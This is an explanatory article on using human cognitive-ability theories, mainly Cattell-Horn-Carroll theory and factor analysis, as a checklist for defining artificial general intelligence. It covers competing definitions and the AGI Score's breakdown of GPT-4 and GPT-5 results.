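# Human cognitive abilities as a checklist for artificial general intelligence: Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and core knowledge

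## Why psychology is used to define artificial general intelligence

Researchers roughly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose cognitive abilities match a human's in breadth and level. They disagree about which human sets the standard (an average adult, a well-educated one, or the best expert in each field) and about which abilities count. Several groups have tried to settle these questions by using a list of the mental abilities that psychologists attribute to people as a checklist, and testing an AI system on each one.

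Researchers turn to psychology to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) because there is no generally accepted empirical test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

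Huang had already claimed in March that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered him an unusual standard, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said an AI could already do this, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His two answers could both be right because he was applying a different standard in each.

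In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tried to show how much the choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, including the one based on psychological testing, and could not be judged under the economic family for lack of data on how much human labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is little more than an illustration. Still, it shows why further evidence about what a system can do won't settle a disagreement between people who define AGI differently.

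### Where the term came from

The earliest known definition of artificial general intelligence was largely about replacing people at work. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of a human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". Recent quotations often leave out "industrial or military". His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or have abilities the job didn't require.

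Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term independently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled *Real AI*. Goertzel thought that title was too controversial, and Legg suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

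Goertzel liked the name partly because it echoed psychology's general factor, or g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. He was less happy with the word "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others. The book's definition required a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Kahn observes that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

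### Three kinds of definition

People have since filled the gap in three main ways.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on output. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A much cruder definition emerged in 2024, when the technology publication The Information reported that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Economic definitions concern something that people outside the field care about, and accountants can check at least some of them. But profit depends on prices, competition and law as well as on the machine, so a narrow product with enough customers could meet the contract's definition, while a system with every human ability could fail to meet it because it was too expensive to run.

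A task definition names things to be done. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine passes if a judge reading a typed conversation can't reliably tell it from a person. The AGI Society lists many successors, including a "Coffee Test", a "Robot Student Test" and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used tasks to argue that AGI is already here. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

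- ordinary literacy and conversation;
- expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have cleared the first two, and that nobody demands the last of a person.

The usual objection is that success on a set of tasks may not carry over to tasks outside it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise this objection in their reply to the *Nature* comment, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They hold that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on fixed sets of tests (benchmarks) was never enough. Their history fits Goertzel's book well but fits Gubrud less well, since he cared mostly about whether the machine could do the job.

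Task definitions also depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, uses its own standard: performance as good as most human experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer. By that standard, it judges Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The post notes that the standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Including them might well change the verdict.

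An ability-based definition specifies the capacities people use to perform tasks, rather than the tasks themselves. Legg told an interviewer that a machine qualifies as AGI once it can do the "kinds of cognitive things" that people can ordinarily do. Kahn responded by asking which things, and which people. Psychology can help answer these questions because psychologists have spent decades sorting mental abilities, building tests for them and recording how samples of people score. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give this research as their reason for starting from human cognition. Separate scores for memory, reasoning and attention might also show engineers what a system lacks, which a profit figure can't do.

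The drawback of using psychology is that humans become the standard, and it isn't obvious that they should be. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter in artificial systems, and that machines will have cognitive processes that people lack.

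### What the author of a checklist has to show

Anyone who defines AGI by a list of abilities commits to three claims: every ability on the list is necessary, the abilities are sufficient together, and a test can establish whether a system has each one. Different evidence would refute each claim.

An ability is not necessary for general intelligence if a generally intelligent being can lack it. Chen and colleagues argue that control of a body doesn't belong on the list, because the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Burnell and colleagues claim that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a weaker claim than saying the system has no general intelligence, since Hawking was also unable to do some things that most people can do.

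If a system passed every item on the checklist but still couldn't do something that people ordinarily can, the checklist would not be sufficient for general intelligence. Either the list omits an ability, or the system has the listed abilities but can't combine them. A learner driver, for example, may steer, brake and read road signs well separately but drive badly in traffic. Burnell and colleagues add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, to cover abilities used together. They hypothesize that their list is complete.

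Even a perfect list of abilities may not be testable. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking). An ability that nobody can measure properly may belong in a definition of AGI, but it can't yet help anyone decide whether a system meets that definition.

### Two places to get a list

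The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Based on test scores, it classifies the abilities on which people differ into three levels: general ability at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors used the theory to build a ten-part definition of AGI.

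The core-knowledge account comes from the study of infants and animals. Its proponents hold that humans are born with, or very soon develop, a few systems for representing objects, agents, number, space and the like, and that later learning builds on these systems. Nearly everyone has these abilities, so a classification based on differences between people could easily miss them. The AI researcher François Chollet drew on this account for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

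### The vocabulary of testing

Both lists depend on measuring cognitive abilities, which cannot be observed directly. A cognitive *ability* is a capacity to perform a class of mental tasks, and observers infer it from what someone does. The same is true of physical abilities. For example, a sleeping swimmer can still swim, though nothing she is doing shows it. A *test* is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, like an optician's eye chart.

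*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam with long written problems has poor construct validity for a child who reads slowly, because a low mark may reflect the child's reading rather than their arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues identify the same problem as a source of uncertainty in AI evaluation, where questions meant to test one faculty may draw on several.

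*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two groups of test-takers. Put exactly, once a person's ability is fixed, membership of one group or the other should make no difference to the probability of any score:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

If a test of reasoning uses questions about baseball, someone who grew up with the game will tend to score higher than an equally good reasoner who didn't, so the same score will mean different things in the United States and in France. For AGI, the two groups are people and machines, and nothing guarantees in advance that the same score means the same thing for both.

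A *human baseline* is the set of scores that a defined sample of people get on the same tasks. The choice of people matters, just as finishing in the top half is much harder in an Olympic final than in a village fun run. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the machine.

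*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It is like a pupil seeing the exam paper the night before. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, so any published test could end up in the training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test sets.

### Having an ability and showing it

All of these terms rest on the difference between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. A tourist can recite a memorised French sentence perfectly without knowing the language, while a French speaker with laryngitis knows the language but can't speak it.

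Machines have long appeared to have cognitive abilities that they lack. Eliza, a chatbot built at MIT in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist using mostly hard-coded rules and hid its weak grasp of language with stock replies such as "Tell me more". Some users believed that it understood them. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition, also with very few human cognitive skills.

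A comment signed Tim Maudlin under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a hypothetical look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible typed input. The table would pass any test taken at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people intelligent by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have brains like ours. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery, he writes, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shelves with convincing fakes.

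The look-up table argument seems hard to answer as a point about what intelligence is. It matters less for a practical test, because nobody can build the table, and a system that has only stored answers will do badly on new, private questions. Private questions don't remove all doubt, because a system might still use a shortcut that works on every question of that type but on nothing else.

The opposite error, failing a system that has the ability being tested, gets less attention. This can happen because the questions came in an awkward format, because the testers withheld a tool the system normally uses, or because its output happened to be poor on that run. Burnell and colleagues note that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines, and that a generative AI system can produce very different results when given the same task several times. They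 recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats and estimating the uncertainty around every score. Precautions against one error can also make the other more likely. For example, an examiner who makes the questions stranger to prevent a system from relying on memorised answers may fail it for not understanding the instructions.

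## The Cattell-Horn-Carroll map of human abilities

A single test score can't show which ability produced it, so psychologists give many tests to the same people and look at which scores rise and fall together. CHC theory came out of about a century of such studies. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) calls it the most widely recognised classification of human cognitive abilities, though he isn't neutral, since he helped develop it.

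The British psychologist Charles Spearman began this work in 1904, when he noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Later researchers found the same pattern, now called the *positive manifold*, in cognitive tests of nearly every kind. Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, g, plus something specific to that test. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that he thought of g as a capacity to perceive relations and deduce new information from them, and speculated that it came from a kind of "mental energy" in the brain.

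### Factor analysis with four tests

Factor analysis explains a table of correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together.) In the simplest case there is only one factor, F, and a person's score on test *i* is

score_i = λ_i × F + e_i

Here λ_i is the test's *loading*, or how strongly the score depends on the factor F. The term e_i covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this test requires. If all the scores and F are standardized to have a variance of 1, and the e terms are unrelated to F and to one another, then two tests share only F, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

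Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, block rotation 0.6 and map reading 0.5. The predicted correlations are:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | | |
| Block rotation | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | |
| Map reading | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. For these tests the squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.435, so the factor explains about 44% of the variance overall. The other 56% comes from the e terms.

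Researchers can observe the correlations but not the loadings, so they have to work backwards. Here they could recover the loading for vocabulary from three of the correlations: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Real correlations never fit together this exactly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table.

Now suppose the observed correlation between block rotation and map reading is 0.50, but the single factor predicts only 0.30. Something else must connect these two tests. A second factor, on which each test has a loading of about 0.45, would account for the remaining 0.20. A psychologist would probably call this factor spatial ability. The broad abilities in CHC theory are roughly factors of this kind.

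The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. John Carroll, the third psychologist in the theory's name, wrote that factor analysis "depends more on art than science", and that people who rely uncritically on the software risk making fools of themselves.

### From Spearman to a merged theory

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone used factor analysis to argue for several separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, space, memory and reasoning. Others combined his abilities with Spearman's g by arranging them in levels. In Philip Vernon's 1950 scheme, g stood above two large groups of abilities, one verbal and educational and the other practical and mechanical. Each of these contained smaller groups.

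Raymond Cattell studied under Spearman but came to doubt that there was only one general ability. He distinguished fluid intelligence (Gf), which is reasoning in new situations with little help from prior knowledge, from crystallized intelligence (Gc), the knowledge and skills a person gains through learning and experience. A traveller uses fluid intelligence to work out an unfamiliar ticket machine and crystallized intelligence to read its instructions. Cattell also proposed that people build crystallized intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn.

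Studies of ageing give this distinction some support that doesn't depend on factor analysis. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, summarise lifespan studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier, while crystallized knowledge peaks later and holds up longer. They warn that such estimates are sensitive to participants dropping out and to practice on repeated tests. Still, if the two were one ability, it would be odd for them to age so differently.

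Cattell's student John Horn identified further broad abilities, and by 1991 he had nine or ten. Horn rejected g altogether.

In 1993 Carroll published *Human Cognitive Abilities*, an 800-page book for which he had reanalysed more than 460 datasets. He arranged abilities in three levels, or *strata*. The review *Giftedness* (2026) counts eight broad abilities and more than 70 specific ones in his scheme, with the general factor, g, at the top. Horn compared the book to Mendeleev's periodic table, although Carroll had put back the general factor that Horn had spent years trying to remove.

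The datasets date from 1925 to 1987. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a systematic review written from an African perspective, lists where they came from. South Africa is the only African country on the list, and most of the others are European or English-speaking. CHC theory is therefore based mainly on people from a fairly narrow range of societies.

Test publishing played a large part in the merger. Carroll and Horn met Richard Woodcock, an author of the Woodcock-Johnson test battery, in Dallas in March 1986, and the next edition of the battery broadly followed Cattell and Horn's theory. In 1997 Kevin McGrew proposed a combined framework for interpreting tests. Two years later Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to agree to a joint name, largely so that the people developing two batteries for the same publisher would share a vocabulary. McGrew and Joel Schneider later revised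 the list of abilities.

McGrew compares the merger to an "arranged marriage". Horn and Carroll never settled their disagreement over g, and both were annoyed that the single name suggested they had. McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

### The three levels

Estimates of the number of narrow abilities vary. Bulut, Cormier and colleagues (2021), in *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities*, count more than 70, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* puts the number at over 100.

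A single test can involve all three levels. In the Woodcock-Johnson test Numbers Reversed, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it backwards. This requires the narrow ability to hold and rearrange a few items in mind, which is part of the broad ability of working memory. In McGrew's analysis of the Woodcock-Johnson's third edition, the test has a loading of 0.58 on g and 0.40 on working memory. His model treats the two factors as uncorrelated, so the squared loadings can be added: g explains about 34% of the variance in scores and working memory another 16%. The remaining half comes from other things, including measurement error.

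The table lists the broad abilities. The first ten sample tests are from the Woodcock-Johnson battery, and McGrew uses each to help represent the ability beside it. For the other eight abilities, the table gives a typical kind of task.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems | Concept Formation: work out the rule that separates two sets of shapes |
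| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Language and general knowledge | General Information: say where one would find an object and what it is for |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding and rearranging information for a few seconds | Numbers Reversed: repeat digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information | Visual-Auditory Learning: learn symbols that stand for words, then read sentences made of them |
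| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Producing stored information quickly | Retrieval Fluency: name as many things of one kind as possible in a minute |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple tasks fast and accurately | Visual Matching: find the two identical numbers in each row |
| Visual-spatial processing (Gv) | Imagining and comparing shapes | Block Rotation: pick out the same figure seen from another angle |
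| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Sound Blending: hear separate speech sounds and say the word |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematics a person has learned | Calculation: do written sums |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Literacy | Letter-Word Identification: read words aloud |
| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Expertise outside the common culture | An examination in a specialist subject |
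| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding quickly to a signal | Press a button when a light comes on |
| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving fast | Tap a finger as often as possible in ten seconds |
| Psychomotor abilities (Gp) | Strength, steadiness and coordination | Hold a thin rod in a hole without touching the sides |
| Tactile abilities (Gh) | Making sense of touch | Name an object by feeling it |
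| Kinesthetic abilities (Gk) | Sensing the position of one's own body | Return an arm to an earlier position with eyes closed |
| Olfactory abilities (Go) | Making sense of smell | Identify common odours |
| Emotional intelligence (Gei) | Perceiving and understanding emotions | Name the emotion in a photographed face |

A recent revision split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, and added emotional intelligence, bringing an earlier list of 16 broad abilities to 18. The evidence for these abilities is very uneven. Bulut and colleagues name seven that test batteries commonly measure: comprehension-knowledge, fluid reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed, auditory processing, visual-spatial ability, and long-term storage and retrieval. McGrew considers emotional intelligence, the movement abilities, and the senses of touch and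 smell new or under-researched. He also lists quantitative knowledge as an area that needs more work, although schools have long tested it.

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their ten-part definition of AGI from the middle level.

### Abilities that everyone has

Factor analysis starts from differences between people, and this is the main limitation of CHC theory as a list of what a mind needs. The correlation between two tests, X and Y, is

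r = covariance(X, Y) ÷ (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

The covariance measures how much the two scores vary together, and the standard deviation measures how widely one test's scores are spread. If every healthy adult gets 20 out of 20 on X, its standard deviation is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero, so X can't load on any factor, however important the ability it tests. A test designer would probably have dropped X already, because it doesn't distinguish between people.

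CHC theory has no factor for knowing that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, or that two solid objects can't occupy the same space, because adults don't differ enough in this knowledge to produce a correlation. Similarly, a factor analysis of a few hundred cars' results on fifty road tests could find abilities like acceleration, braking and fuel economy, but it wouldn't find "having wheels", because every car has them.

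The abilities that factor analysis finds depend on who takes the tests, because it can only detect abilities in which those people differ. Reading and writing form a broad ability because literate people vary widely in reading skill. The factor would disappear in a society without writing, where everyone would score zero, or in one where everyone read perfectly. Most people recognise faces easily, but some lose the ability after a stroke. If researchers tested enough of these patients alongside everyone else, differences in basic face recognition would become much easier to detect.

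An ability on which people don't differ produces no factor, and Carroll was cautious about what a factor can show even when people do differ. He thought factor analysis was most useful in what he called a negative sense. If two tests don't correlate, the mental processes behind them are probably different. He was much slower to conclude that correlated tests involve the same processes, so an ability with one name may still involve several.

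A defender of CHC theory could reply that the tests depend on the shared abilities anyway, so a person who couldn't see a block as a solid object would reveal the problem by doing terribly at Block Rotation. This is a reasonable answer for people, who all see blocks in much the same way, but a weaker one for a test-taker that might reach the right answer by another route. A low score on its own also wouldn't be enough to determine whether the test-taker had trouble seeing objects or rotating them.

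### Whether the broad abilities are worth measuring

Some researchers accept g but doubt that psychologists learn much from scoring the abilities below it. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued this in 2019, when the journal *Applied Measurement in Education* devoted an issue to criticism of CHC theory. According to McGrew and colleagues, Canivez's group holds that tests measure g reliably in individuals and that g predicts important outcomes. The group argues that psychologists should stop interpreting scores for the broad abilities, because these scores are unreliable once g is accounted for and add very little information.

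The disagreement is partly about where to put g in the model. Canivez's group uses a *bifactor* model, in which g acts directly on every test and the broad abilities explain only what is left over. Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and their colleagues use a *higher-order* model, in which g acts on the broad abilities, which in turn act on the tests. They find that some broad abilities help to explain achievement in particular school subjects even with g in the model. McGrew and colleagues object that the bifactor approach assumes from the start that most of the variance belongs to a dominant g, although McGrew used a bifactor model himself in a paper he wrote in Carroll's honour.

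That paper has the largest set of figures on the question. In May 2003, a few weeks before Carroll died, he and McGrew ran a factor analysis of 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. McGrew completed the planned second stage in 2022. Every test loaded positively on g. The loadings ranged from 0.25 for Visual Closure (recognising an incomplete or distorted picture) to 0.86 for Verbal Comprehension, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50.

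McGrew's squared loadings suggest that broad abilities differ greatly in how much they add beyond g. In Verbal Comprehension, g accounts for about 74% of the variance and comprehension-knowledge for 20%. In Pair Cancellation, a speed test in which people mark repeated pairs of pictures, g accounts for 18% and processing speed for 62%. A psychologist who kept only the g score would lose fairly little information about the first test but most of the information about the second. Canivez's complaint therefore seems much stronger for verbal knowledge than for speed.

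McGrew also combined tests into scores for broad abilities and estimated how strongly each one was linked to reading and mathematics after allowing for all the others. Among the 670 people with complete data, auditory processing had a direct link with reading (0.14) but none with mathematics. Fluid reasoning was more closely linked with mathematics (0.42) than with reading (0.22), and comprehension-knowledge was more closely linked with reading (0.35) than with mathematics (0.20). This pattern would be hard to explain if only g mattered. The 0.42 figure is probably too high, though. McGrew points out that two of the three tests behind his fluid reasoning score involve numbers or a miniature system of mathematical logic.

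John Wasserman, who had been involved in the test development that gave rise to the CHC name, raised different objections in 2019. He argued that the theory explains little, fails to make testable predictions and is too closely tied to the Woodcock-Johnson tests. His last objection is that the reasoning is circular, because the test developers used the theory to design the tests and then used scores on the tests to confirm the theory.

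McGrew concedes that the criticism had some merit in the early years but calls it "moot" today. He cites a later analysis of 66 tests from six different batteries, with more than 3,900 people, in which all but one of the tests fitted its CHC classification. This is better evidence than his own 46-test analysis, which can't address the criticism because it used only Woodcock-Johnson data. The later analysis isn't entirely independent, however, because McGrew himself says CHC theory became the basis for developing and interpreting most major intelligence tests. Tests written by people unfamiliar with the theory would provide a stricter check.

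Wasserman's complaint about explanation is harder to answer. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly argues that CHC theory describes how abilities cluster without explaining why. A classification of human abilities can be useful without explaining them, but it can't establish which ones an artificial general intelligence must have.

### Is g a cause or a summary?

The letter g has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Psychometric g* is the factor that an analyst extracts from a table of correlations, and hardly anybody disputes that this can be done. *Theoretical g* is whatever in the brain produces that factor. Spearman thought it had a single cause, while Horn thought g was only a statistical abstraction. Cattell took a position in between, proposing several general capacities, such as fluid reasoning, memory and speed. Carroll believed that g might well reflect something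 biological, but he admitted in later work that it could be a "mathematical artifact".

A general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose three independent mental processes, *a*, *b* and *c*, vary equally from person to person. The first test depends on *a* and *b*, the second on *b* and *c*, and the third on *c* and *a*. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5. An analyst using the earlier formula would calculate 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, take the square root, and report a general factor on which each test has a loading of 0.71, even though no process is common to all three tests.

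*Process overlap theory* is a more realistic version of this idea. According to its proponents, each test uses many processes, and some of these, especially the ones that control attention and working memory, are used in a great many tests. A person with poor attention will then do worse on all of those tests, however good their other processes are. In *mutualism*, separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, the words make explanations easier to follow, and so on, until abilities that began independently have become correlated. McGrew and colleagues compare g, on such views, to a car's horsepower, which is a real and useful number but not a part of the engine.

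Jan-Eric Gustafsson had found that fluid reasoning was hard to tell apart from g, and if the two were the same, g would at least have a psychological meaning. But when McGrew ran a higher-order version of his and Carroll's analysis, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on g, well short of 1. Comprehension-knowledge (0.89), reading and writing (0.88), quantitative knowledge (0.88) and working memory (0.85) all loaded higher. So g in this battery looks at least as close to what people learn at school as to fluid reasoning.

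McGrew concludes that the results favour Carroll's model, which includes a general factor (g), over Horn's, which does not. The results suggest that a general factor describes these scores well, but they can't show that it causes the scores, because overlapping processes could produce much the same correlations. McGrew and colleagues report that network models, which connect tests directly to one another and have no general factor, have given equally plausible accounts of the structure of intelligence tests.

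Training studies might be a better way to decide between g and mutualism. If abilities strengthen one another, as mutualism proposes, improving one should eventually improve others. Researchers once hoped that practice on working-memory tasks would raise fluid intelligence, but closer examination didn't confirm the effect. This counts against mutualism, though a few weeks of practice may be too little to show what happens over a whole childhood. Attempts to raise g have mostly failed too, so its supporters can't cite a successful experiment either.

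### Gardner's rival list

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, drew up a different list in the 1980s. His theory of multiple intelligences began with seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalist intelligence for recognising plants, animals and the like. Correlations between test scores were only a small part of his evidence. He also asked whether brain damage could destroy an ability while sparing the rest, whether there were prodigies who excelled at it alone, and whether it had a plausible evolutionary history.

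One advantage of Gardner's approach over factor analysis is that an ability can qualify even if healthy people hardly differ on it. If an injury removes the ability to recognise melodies but leaves speech intact, that is evidence that the two abilities are separate, however strongly they correlate among healthy people.

The main difficulty for Gardner is the positive manifold, because tests of linguistic, logical and spatial intelligence shouldn't correlate if these intelligences were independent. Gardner can reply that most of these tests are short pencil-and-paper exercises, which might correlate because they all reward the same test-taking skills. This could account for some of the correlation, but probably not all of it, since the Woodcock-Johnson also includes tests in which people listen and answer aloud, and these load on g as well. His criteria for an intelligence are also looser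 than a correlation table, so it's hard to say why there should be eight intelligences rather than six or twenty.

The two lists have moved somewhat closer together because CHC theory's newer and less certain broad abilities, such as emotional intelligence and the movement abilities, cover some of what Gardner accused intelligence tests of ignoring.

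## The AGI Score: ten CHC-based abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) uses CHC theory to define AGI and to score AI systems out of 100. Its 33 authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* comment. The paper calls CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and refers readers to the criticisms by Wasserman and by Canivez and Youngstrom without discussing them.

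### The well-educated adult

Under the paper's definition, an AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a person's abilities, and proficiency is their depth. The comparison is with one person, so an AGI doesn't need the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, such as knowing both heart surgery and patent law.

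"A Definition of AGI" also distinguishes AGI from economic value, citing the iPhone as a narrow product that earns billions. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

"Well-educated" here means more than having a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. That person would need to reach the 90th percentile on a test of abstract reasoning, solve competition-level algebra problems and do multivariable calculus. Very few people would reach 100%, though Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes it as the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues give human results for some of the tests but not for the whole list, so it's unclear what an actual well-educated adult would score.

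A system earns points by meeting fixed standards, much as a learner driver passes a driving test. An IQ score works differently, because it compares one person with other people. An AGI Score of 57% doesn't mean that a system does better than 57% of adults, or that it is 57% as intelligent as an adult.

### How the 100 points are divided

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. The weights are equal both to reward breadth and because it is unclear which abilities matter most in a machine. Fluid reasoning predicts people's performance on many other cognitive tasks, but it may not do so for AI systems, so it gets no extra weight.

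The ten abilities divide into 47 parts, each worth 1 to 6 points. The table shows the parts, the broad CHC abilities that the paper's appendices link to each of the ten, and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Related CHC ability | Parts and maximum points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Gc, Gkn | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
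| Reading and writing | Grw | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Gq | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Gf | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Gwm | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
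| Long-term memory storage | Gl | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Gr | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Gv | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Ga | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Gs, Gt, partly Gps | Ten simple timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
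| **Total** | | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues first put GPT-5's total at 58% because their summary table listed 5 points for working memory. But the detailed working memory scores add up to only 4: 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combinations of these. Their project website gives the corrected total of 57%.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Thirteen of these came from mathematics and reasoning. Another twelve came from tasks involving images or sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 in working memory. Its scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not improve.

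The scoring rules vary from part to part. In science, a system gets both points if it earns the top grade of 5 on the American Advanced Placement exams in two of three subjects, so it could get full marks without knowing any chemistry. In visual perception, a system gets 2 points for being proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning a picture, and 4 points for being proficient at all five, so improving from one task to four would not change its score.

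### Seven out of ten for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning is the paper's name for fluid reasoning. GPT-4 got nothing for it. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points.

Deduction is worth 2 points. The test is LogiQA 2.0, a set of written logic problems, and a system passes with 86% correct, which is the human level. GPT-5 got both points.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, is also worth 2 points. In one sample question, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she knows about the mould. She doesn't, although the reader does. A system has to reach the human level on two sets of such questions, 87.5% and 85.4%. GPT-5 again got both points.

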